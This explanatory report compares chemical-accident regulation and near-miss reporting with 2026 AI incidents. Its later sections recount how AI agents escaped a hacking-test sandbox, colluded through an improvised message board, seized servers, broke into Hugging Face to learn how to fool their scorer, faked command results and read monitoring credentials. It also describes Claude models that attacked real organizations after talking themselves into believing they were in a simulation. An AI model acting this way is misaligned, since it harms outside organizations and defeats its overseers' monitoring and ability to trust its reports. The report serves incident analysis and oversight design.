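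In February 2004 the Board voted unanimously to rate OSHA's response unacceptable, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals* (2004). Henshaw defended OSHA's approach as sound. The American Chemistry Council, the main trade association for chemical manufacturers, also favored outreach and said it was publishing a free guidebook. It pointed to the Board's own finding that a large majority of reactive accidents happened where the technical information needed to prevent them already existed.

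The council correctly reported the study's finding that published literature already described the hazard in more than 90 percent of the incidents. But the study also found that the companies it surveyed generally did not use the available software and reference works. Some of these could identify a hazard without laboratory testing, so cost is a weak explanation for not using them. Carolyn Merritt, then the Board's chairman, told a House committee, "The problem with voluntary programs is not everyone volunteers." A free guidebook helps companies that want to check for hazards but don't know where to look, while a legal duty also reaches companies that see no reason to check.

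OSHA eventually satisfied the Board's request to keep records of reactive incidents, which it had refused in November 2003. In December 2013 it announced that it was considering changes to PSM, and it then began collecting data on process safety incidents. The Board closed the request as acceptably completed in October 2021, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. OSHA had said it was gathering the data to support a revision of the rule, but although it now had better evidence, it still had not made the revision 19 years after the original request.

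The Board renewed its main request after a December 2020 explosion at Optima Belle, a West Virginia company that was drying a chlorine-based compound for another company. The compound decomposed, killing one worker, and authorities told everyone within two miles to stay indoors, an order that lasted more than four hours. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) gives the new wording, which replaced the 2002 recommendation in July 2023. The new version keeps the core request but names current test standards and databases, and adds a measure of how long a runaway reaction takes to reach its fastest rate when no heat can escape.

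The Board repeated its requests to both agencies in its May 2026 Louisville report. By its count, 15 of the incidents it had investigated since the 2002 study involved reactive chemicals that the two rules did not cover. Those incidents killed 31 people, including 15 in the 2013 ammonium nitrate explosion at a fertilizer company in West, Texas.

These deaths don't show how many lives a broader rule would have saved. The Bayer accident is one of the 15, because neither agency lists methomyl. But OSHA's rule applied to the plant because of other chemicals there, and Bayer already knew about the hazard. Broader coverage would have done little good there without better inspection.

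The case is stronger for Louisville, where the plant let its hazard reviews lapse once outside pressure ended. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that a legal duty to continue them would have made the designers of Reactor 6 much more likely to learn of the hazard.

### The rules and the Board in 2026

OSHA's revision of PSM is still on its regulatory agenda, but the agency isn't working toward a date. OSHA's September 2025 agenda listed the revision under "long-term actions." Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reports that the next agenda came out on July 3, 2026. That agenda kept the revision in the same category. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* (2026) explains that this means OSHA expects to take no new regulatory action on it within 12 months.

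The EPA has changed its rule three times since 2017 without extending it to reactive hazards. It strengthened the rule in 2017, repealed several major additions in 2019 and strengthened it again in March 2024. On February 24, 2026, it proposed loosening the rule again. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would revise, among other things, the requirement that some plants analyze whether safer technology is available. Many of the 2024 requirements have not yet taken effect, and the proposal would change several due to begin in May 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

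*View Rule*, the federal government's agenda entry for the proposal, estimates that it would save companies $235 million to $242 million a year. The EPA argues that the 2024 rule duplicates other requirements and imposes burdens without specific data showing that they reduce accidents. It also wants to bring its rule closer to OSHA's. That would simplify compliance, but OSHA's rule has the same gap for mixtures and process conditions.

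In its August summary, *EPA proposes significant revisions to Risk Management Program regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule by the end of the year. The agenda entry still listed the rule as a proposal in late October.

The Board's future is uncertain. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026) reported that President Trump's administrations had proposed eliminating the Board's funding in five budget requests before Congress voted in January 2026 to give it $14 million for the year. The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* contains a sixth such proposal. A later House spending bill would have cut the Board's funding to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board Amid Longview Disaster*.

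On June 3, eight days after the Longview tank failed, the House Appropriations Committee restored the full $14 million. Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents Longview, proposed the amendment, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026). By August the House and Senate had each passed a stopgap bill that would keep most agencies at their 2026 funding into December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026).

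The administration's stated reason is that the Board duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA, according to Control Global's *Chemical Safety Board faces closure* (2025). All three investigate accidents, but the 2002 study is evidence against the claim. OSHA's database contained 70 percent of the reactive incidents that the Board's staff found, yet OSHA had not classified any of them as reactive. Companies had told the EPA about only a quarter of those incidents that happened between mid-1994 and mid-1999. The two agencies also lack the Board's independence.

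### Who must investigate and who must report

American companies have duties to investigate some near misses themselves, but hardly any duty to tell others about them.

PSM requires a company to investigate any incident that caused, or "could reasonably have resulted in," a catastrophic release of a covered chemical. The company must start within 48 hours. The team must include at least one person who knows the process, and a contractor's employee if the incident involved the contractor's work. Its report must describe what happened, the contributing factors and any recommendations. The company must resolve the recommendations, record what it did, review the report with the workers whose jobs it affects, and keep the report for five years. The EPA's rule imposes a very similar duty on the plants it regulates most strictly.

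| Duty | Trigger | What the company does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSM investigation | Catastrophic release of a covered chemical, or an event that could reasonably have led to one | Investigates and keeps the report | Start within 48 hours |
| CSB reporting rule | Accidental release that causes a death, a hospital admission or at least $1 million in property damage | Reports to the CSB | 8 hours |
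| OSHA injury reporting | Work-related death or hospital admission | Reports to OSHA | 8 hours for a death, 24 for a hospital admission |
| Federal spill reporting | Release of a listed substance above a set quantity | Calls the National Response Center | Immediately |

The PSM duty is the only one of the four that can apply when nothing has escaped and nobody is hurt, but it depends on the company's judgment of what could have happened. A supervisor who thinks an overheated batch threatens only the quality of a dye will not conclude that it could have caused a catastrophe. The duty therefore works best where people already understand the hazard, and those people are also the most likely to investigate without being told.

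The duty also does not require a company to share what it learns with anyone outside. OSHA can ask for the report during an inspection, but another plant running the same reaction may never hear of it.

The EPA's 2017 amendments would have required companies to look for the root causes of near misses as well as accidents. The EPA repealed that requirement in 2019, before companies had to comply. The 2024 amendments restored the requirement, but only for accidents that cause specified kinds of harm.

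Under the 1990 law that created it, the Board had to require reports of accidental releases, but it had not done so by 2019, when a federal judge ordered it to issue a rule within a year. The rule took effect in March 2020. A company that has called the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills, can comply by sending the Board its report number within 30 minutes of the call. If Congress abolished the Board, these reports would stop unless another agency took over collecting them.

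The Board's rule does not require companies to report near misses. Morton's eight overheated batches and T2's Batch 5 would not have met its thresholds. At Longview, the thinning tank wall was not a release, so the rule would have required a report only after the tank failed and people died.

A reporting rule based on harm is easy to apply, because a company can tell within hours whether someone has died or gone to the hospital, and a regulator can check. But harm often depends on luck, such as whether anyone was standing nearby, so the rule can miss dangerous events. A duty to report anything that might have been serious would bring in many more reports, most of them about minor problems, and would let companies argue that an event was harmless. A rule could avoid the problems of both approaches by naming observable events, such as a reactor exceeding its safe temperature, a relief device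 opening or an inspector rating a tank unfit for service. Rules for AI incidents could likewise be based on harm, potential harm or named events.

### The European rules

The European Union's main law on chemical accidents, the Seveso Directive, is named after a town in Italy. In July 1976 a runaway reaction overheated a reactor near the town and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound. The first version of the directive followed in 1982 and the current version in 2012.

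Like the American rules, the directive applies to plants that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances. But it covers whole categories of hazard as well as named chemicals, and a plant must also count dangerous substances that it could foreseeably produce if it lost control of a process. The directive therefore covers some reactive hazards that the American lists leave out. It would probably not have covered the Louisville syrup, because the gas that burst the reactor was mostly carbon dioxide and steam, which the directive does not classify as dangerous.

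National governments must report major accidents to the European Commission, normally within a year. Some thresholds concern harm, such as one death or six people hospitalized for at least 24 hours. Others can apply even if nobody is hurt. Governments must report a fire, explosion or accidental discharge that involves at least 5 percent of the quantity that puts a plant under the directive's strictest requirements. They must also report an evacuation of more than two hours if the number of people multiplied by the number of hours is at least 500, as when 200 people are evacuated for three hours.

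Under the directive, governments should also report accidents and near misses below the thresholds if they consider them especially useful for preventing major accidents. The reports go into eMARS, a public database run by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, where engineers at other companies can look for incidents like their own.

This arrangement limits trivial reports by filtering near misses before they reach the database. But each government decides which near misses are interesting enough to report, and it can only report those it hears about. Companies must have an internal system for reporting near misses, particularly those in which a protective measure failed, and inspectors must investigate serious ones. If a company fails to recognize a near miss, though, the only record of it may be a batch sheet.

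### Texas City and the wrong measure of safety

On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a disposal system and out of a vent stack, and its vapor exploded. The blast killed 15 people, all in or near portable trailers, and injured about 180. The disposal system had released flammable vapor several times before without such consequences.

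The refinery's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history, which gave BP some reason to think the refinery was getting safer. At the CSB's urging, the company set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

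Injury rates mostly measure common accidents such as falls and cuts. A company can reduce these with better footwear and handrails, but those measures don't stop a tower from overflowing. Heinrich's triangle, the idea that minor and major events share causes, is a poor guide if the minor events are of a different kind from the major ones.

The absence of explosions is not a much better measure, because explosions are rare. Suppose one refinery has a 1 in 50 chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 1 in 500 chance. The first is ten times as dangerous, but it still has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without an explosion, compared with 98 percent for the second. After ten years without an explosion, a manager would still have very little evidence of which refinery he was running.

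The Board therefore recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the United Steelworkers union develop a standard for measuring process safety directly. API published the standard in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. It sorts indicators into four tiers, from releases that did serious harm to weaknesses in how a plant is run.

| Tier | What a company counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
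| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or of a large quantity | The explosion of Bayer's residue treater |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences, or of a smaller quantity | A leak that causes a minor injury |
| 3 | Challenges to safeguards, such as exceeding a safe limit or failing an inspection | Morton's overheated batches; Longview's first tank inspection |
| 4 | Weaknesses in management, such as overdue reviews and repairs | The 48 open items in Bayer's memo |

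Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging indicators, which record releases that have already happened. Tiers 3 and 4 are mostly leading indicators, which can reveal a problem in time to fix it. Most precursors in the five chemical accidents would have belonged in these two tiers. These events are also more frequent, so a plant can see a change in them within months.

However, companies are expected to publish only Tiers 1 and 2. They choose their own indicators for the other two tiers and use them internally, because plants have different limits and their counts of exceeded limits are hard to compare. That is a reasonable objection to ranking plants by these counts, but keeping the counts internal also keeps the earliest warnings from regulators and neighbors. The steelworkers' union withdrew from the committee before the standard appeared. After later refinery accidents, the Board asked Washington and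 California to make refineries report both leading and lagging indicators, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Open Recommendations for PSM modernization*.

The same list includes an unfulfilled request that the Board made after the Texas City explosion. It asked OSHA to require a management-of-change review before a company reorganizes, changes its staffing or cuts a budget in ways that may affect process safety. Such a review might have led Bayer to consider who would advise each crew before it eliminated their supervisors. The petroleum institute acted faster on a narrower recommendation from the Board. In 2007, two years after the explosion, it issued voluntary guidance on where to put portable buildings, as the Chemical Safety Board recounts.

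Leading indicators also depend on what a company already knows about its plant. A company can't count how often its plant exceeds a safe temperature if it has never worked out what that temperature is. A rising count is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the plant is becoming more dangerous or that operators have started to report what they see. Managers whose bonuses depend on a falling count have a reason to discourage those reports.

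## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: alerts that did not stop the evaluation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. More than six weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission. In late June they traced an alert to the evaluation and let it continue. In early July they found that agents had taken over an internal server, repaired it, and restarted the work. The break-in began four days after the restart.

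### A hacking test with fewer safeguards

The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, the company had switched off the filters that keep its public models from dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. Containment therefore depended more on the sandbox. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could all reach an internal server to install software packages.

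Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and agent software its customers get. In some tests, the agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside their task. The instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds, rather than blocking hacking altogether as a filter would. OpenAI could perhaps have kept the instructions during the original evaluation, although they might have changed the scores.

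### Late May: agents online

On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried but failed to get online. On May 12, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had got past the network isolation.

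Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, along with some cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or said how the team classified what it saw, whom it told, or whether it could have stopped the training. The company does not describe any fix that followed.

This was a close precursor of the July break-in, which also depended on agents communicating with each other and getting online. It was easier to interpret than an overheated batch of dye, because agents that should have been offline were online. But the team saw only part of what was happening, and may have thought it was a fault in one training run.

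### June 27: an alert and advice to continue

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that agents were using the server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

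OpenAI does not say why the responders did not stop the evaluation. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so they may have thought suspicious network activity meant the test was working as intended. The control room operator at Bayer made a similar mistake when he thought the heater was warming the residue treater. But the responders had also found agents in separate runs exchanging messages, which the test did not call for.

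The responders may not have known how serious the problem was. According to OpenAI, the agents' administrator control of the server was discovered in July, so the staff who advised continuing the run had probably missed it. Pausing would have given them time to look, but the run continued and the agents kept control of the server for another week.

The word "advised" also leaves unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves or could only make a recommendation to the researchers running it.

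### July 4 to 7: the repair and the restart

Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the package server. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, reports that this outage prompted the investigation that revealed the agents' takeover of the server. If the agents had put less load on the server, OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the takeover.

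OpenAI treated the takeover as a security incident. Over the next two days it took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used to gain control, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software. It then switched to a rebuilt server. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, so the repair probably closed the old route.

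The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. At OpenAI, the internal team had already seen the board in late May, and the responders had seen it on June 27. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect.

The repair fixed a flaw in the software but did not remove the agents' reasons for attacking it. Many still had tasks they could not solve, a lot of time to work on them, and a shared server. The research model had also been trained during the weeks when the message board and unapproved internet access were available. The Louisville plant had made a similarly narrow repair in 2013, when it enlarged the relief valves for one product without finding out which ingredient was dangerous.

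OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. After the company approved the restart, its researchers launched several large experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, at OpenAI's invitation and within limits they agreed with OpenAI.

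The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent was back on the internet about three hours later, at 00:06 on July 8. The agents had found a different, previously unknown flaw, so OpenAI could not have fixed it in advance. But it could have restarted with a few closely watched agents to see whether they would try to get out again.

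### Twelve hundred agents

On July 8, the agents also set up new message boards on the rebuilt server. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between then and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several of the company's internal systems.

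Many of the agents recognized in their reasoning that this went beyond their task. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in anyway, though some only briefly. A few refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, quotes one of them calling the activity "clearly unethical."

OpenAI staff did not know about the attack while it was under way. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down, but could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. If the others had not stopped, Hugging Face would probably have faced a larger attack on July 12.

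The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. The number of agents on the board comes mostly from a text search, so it is more reliable than the findings about what the agents were thinking.

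### What the agents wanted

According to METR and Redwood, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, and it led them to believe that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail them for not using the intended method. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack differently, roughly as an attempt to steal the answers to the test.

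OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack could not raise their scores. The investigators' explanation is more convincing, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. OpenAI's summary is closer to that explanation than the technical report is, since the summary says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag.

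Tasks that seemed impossible drove much of this behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agent that started the main board had spent hours on its task before concluding that nobody could solve it in the intended way.

The May incidents had also begun when agents could not get a file they needed. Someone who compared them with the July 5 takeover could have seen a pattern of agents attacking the systems around them when their tasks were blocked. OpenAI found more evidence of this when it reviewed its training records after the break-in. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data without permission. In some cases, training had rewarded them for getting results this way.

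The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had faked the result of a command. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

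OpenAI and METR describe the effects of this tampering differently. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both can be right if the monitors use logs other than these transcripts. Either way, investigators need a record that the agents cannot reach. Morton's temperature charts stopped at 150 °C, but investigators did not have to consider whether the chemical reaction had altered them.

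### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was at risk. People at OpenAI knew that its agents had reached the internet in May and taken over a server in June, but the company had not yet connected its agents with the attack and was still running ExploitGym.

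At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on the package server. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems again. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

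On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this on July 21.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | How they treated it | What happened to the work |
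|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Message board and disallowed internet access | An internal team | Not disclosed | No stop reported |
| June 27 | Alert about network activity | On-call responders | Traced it to the evaluation and advised continuing | Continued |
| July 4–5 | Outage and takeover of the package server | Incident responders and their leaders | Security incident | Paused, then resumed on July 7 |
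| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI, as a customer | Possible risk to OpenAI's data | Continued |
| July 19 | Alert about account activity | Security responders | Unexpected model behavior | Responders began stopping it the same day |

The classification mattered because it determined what OpenAI tried to fix. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page of running updates, says that the company first understood even the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, which conflicted with what their developers wanted, to solve hard tasks. A security team that finds a flaw in a server will naturally repair it, but someone also had to ask why the agents were attacking the server, as someone at Morton should have asked why the dye kept overheating.

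### Staff accounts and earlier incidents

Press reports suggest that OpenAI had more warnings than its technical report describes, and that time pressure affected its response. Most of these reports rely on unnamed employees.

The most direct account comes from a *New York Times* article of September 29, the opening of which is reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Months before the break-in, two employees told executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. The *Times* had seen messages in which the employees raised their concerns, which is better evidence than recollection alone.

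Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, blames greed and wants OpenAI's management replaced. The article's opening supports a narrower conclusion, that executives received a general warning about monitoring and gave the schedule as their reason for continuing. The account does not establish that the executives knew agents were already getting online, or that the on-call staff felt the same schedule pressure on June 27.

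The warning identified a real weakness. OpenAI was already using software to monitor its models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations where the incident happened.

The Decoder summarizes similar accounts from Reuters and *TIME*. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that the company often ran many evaluations at once, on a system it did not monitor by default, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. An employee told *TIME* that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that OpenAI always tried to patch the holes, but that it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do." If that is right, repeated escapes are a reason to change the approach, because each patch closes only one escape route. Frequent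 escapes can also make the next one seem routine.

OpenAI had stopped a model for this kind of behavior in at least one other case. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), a day before OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, it described pausing a different, pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. So somebody at OpenAI had the authority to stop a model that escaped.

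Another incident became public only in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, in events much like those that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that, by early September, they had known for weeks. The takeover may therefore have been a precursor that nobody at OpenAI recognized until after the July break-in.

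### Hindsight and the new rules

On August 26, OpenAI published two slightly different judgments of its own response. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The summary says they "should have," and adds that weaknesses in how OpenAI responded to and passed on early warning signs contributed to the incident. The stronger wording fits the record better because the June 27 responders could see at the time that agents were using a server in a way nobody had approved, although they could not have known that Hugging Face would be the target.

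The company planned four changes to its incident response:

- Triggers, graded by severity, that determine when staff must escalate a problem. They would cover attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents, and attacks on other companies' security.
- A procedure for passing on such behavior, whether an employee or an automatic monitor notices it.
- A list of the teams that must take part in the response, including safety as well as security staff.
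- Clear decision rights, meaning rules on who can pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The third change addresses the failure on July 5, when the people in charge lacked information that others at OpenAI already had. A rule about who may approve a restart would have helped little by itself, because the approver might not have known about the message board either.

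OpenAI also set a rule that the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors page staff at any hour, and that staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The June 27 alert was correct, but the evaluation continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed evidence that the alert was false to let the evaluation continue.

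That depends on someone rating the alert as severe. The June 27 alert also came from a network monitoring tool, so the 30-minute rule for chain-of-thought alerts would not have covered it. The planned triggers are broader and would include security signals, but a responder who thinks suspicious activity is normal for a hacking test could still give the alert a low rating, unless the triggers name specific events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a run that is supposed to be offline.

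OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it probably makes the monitoring look better than it is, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the June 27 alert, two weeks before the break-in, did not stop the evaluation.

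Fortune (2026) questions whether chain-of-thought monitoring is an effective defense. It cites Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, who noted that these agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language. Future models might not, which would make their intentions much harder to monitor.

### Evidence that the changes are in place

OpenAI has shown that it will stop work after a serious incident. By July 20 it had blocked ExploitGym entirely, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Senior leaders made these costly decisions after a break-in that had become public. An on-call engineer who gets an ambiguous alert at night will find it harder to stop a run.

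The August documents describe some of the changes as already in effect. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The monitors trigger alerts that page researchers and security engineers, who can end an experiment.

Other changes were not yet in place. According to the technical report, OpenAI "is developing" the severity triggers and "will" define who takes part and who decides. OpenAI was also working on a system to shut down an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Neither document gives the severity levels, names the positions that can stop or restart a run, or describes a case in which staff used the 30-minute rule.

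The outside investigation can't show whether the rules work, because its scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. Forlini (2026) also points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. A log would be better evidence. It could record when each severe alert arrived, how staff rated it, whether they paused the run and who approved the restart.

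The new procedure also relies on employees to report misaligned behavior, and a dispute over three firings may have made that harder. Around October 1, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said the three had mishandled sensitive information, but did not link the firings to the incident or to their communication with METR. Tomek Korbak, one of the three and OpenAI's technical contact for METR, said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with the investigators. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the firings had left colleagues "afraid to speak."

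OpenAI has not published its specific reasons for the dismissals, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may become more cautious about passing on a concern. The internal team that saw agents online in late May had the kind of information that OpenAI now needs its staff to report.

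## Anthropic, 2026: incidents found months later in stored transcripts

Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. By the next day it had found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations during hacking tests, in incidents going back to April. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, no alert had gone off and nobody had overruled a warning. The evidence was in stored transcripts that nobody had examined. Anthropic did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August.

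### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models, had built the exercises. Anthropic had switched off its hacking filters, as OpenAI had, and told the models that they had no internet access. The models did have access, so they did not need to break out of the test environment.

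| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's computer and read one person's personal information | Ran out of its budget of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target; took user data | Lost access, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed; entered a security company's database | Session timed out while it was preparing another package |
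| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated company's systems after its own target shut down | Recognized a real company and stopped |

### How Anthropic found them

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that on July 23 the company began reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and stopped all its hacking evaluations. The next day it identified three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed the incidents.

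PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its package during the incident, automatically removed the package in less than an hour. But Anthropic did not learn of the incident until it did its own review.

Once Anthropic looked, it needed about a day to recognize what had happened. Morton's batch sheets were harder to interpret because seeing the danger in them required some knowledge of chemistry. Anthropic's main problem was that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A company that checks one run in ten at random has a 53 percent chance of missing all six of these runs.

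Anthropic used an AI agent for the July search of the transcripts, and the search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Those runs contained the January incident. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which had investigated OpenAI's incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to hacking, and reported the results on September 9. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 percent) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a useful check, but the search was designed to find them. The second stage depended on Claude's judgment, and Anthropic's tests of a different Claude-based monitor showed that a model's written reasoning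 can mislead that monitor.

The January incident happened in exercises from the same contractor as the later incidents, and the model got online by the same route that the research model later used. The model had also accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit the task. The stop command failed because Anthropic had set it up incorrectly, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A reviewer with no knowledge of hacking could have seen from the transcript that the command was broken. If someone had read that transcript in January, Anthropic could have closed the route to the internet before April.

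In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model mistook the same company for the target, and it found accounts in the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI runs had left. If the runs took place at different times, a review of the first might also have prevented the rest.

### The contractor

Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular and said neither company knew about it until July. Anthropic has not explained what each company had assumed. Either could have tested the connection before the evaluations began. Bayer's hazard analysis team made a similar mistake when it relied on an interlock without checking whether operators used it.

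A useful test would have had to cover every machine in the exercise. In the January incident and the one involving the research model, the models reached the internet through other machines, so a check of the model's own computer could have found no problem.

Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular said that the discoveries showed the need for rigorous testing and that it would publish a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

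### The change of diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation, as the prompt had implied. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest at the time, had stopped on its own.

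In September, Anthropic concluded that the models themselves had also behaved badly. It found that their reasoning was biased, because they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and that they were reckless, because they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements.

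The July post already contained some of the evidence against the first diagnosis. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay." It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, which was the correct year.

### Re-running the transcripts

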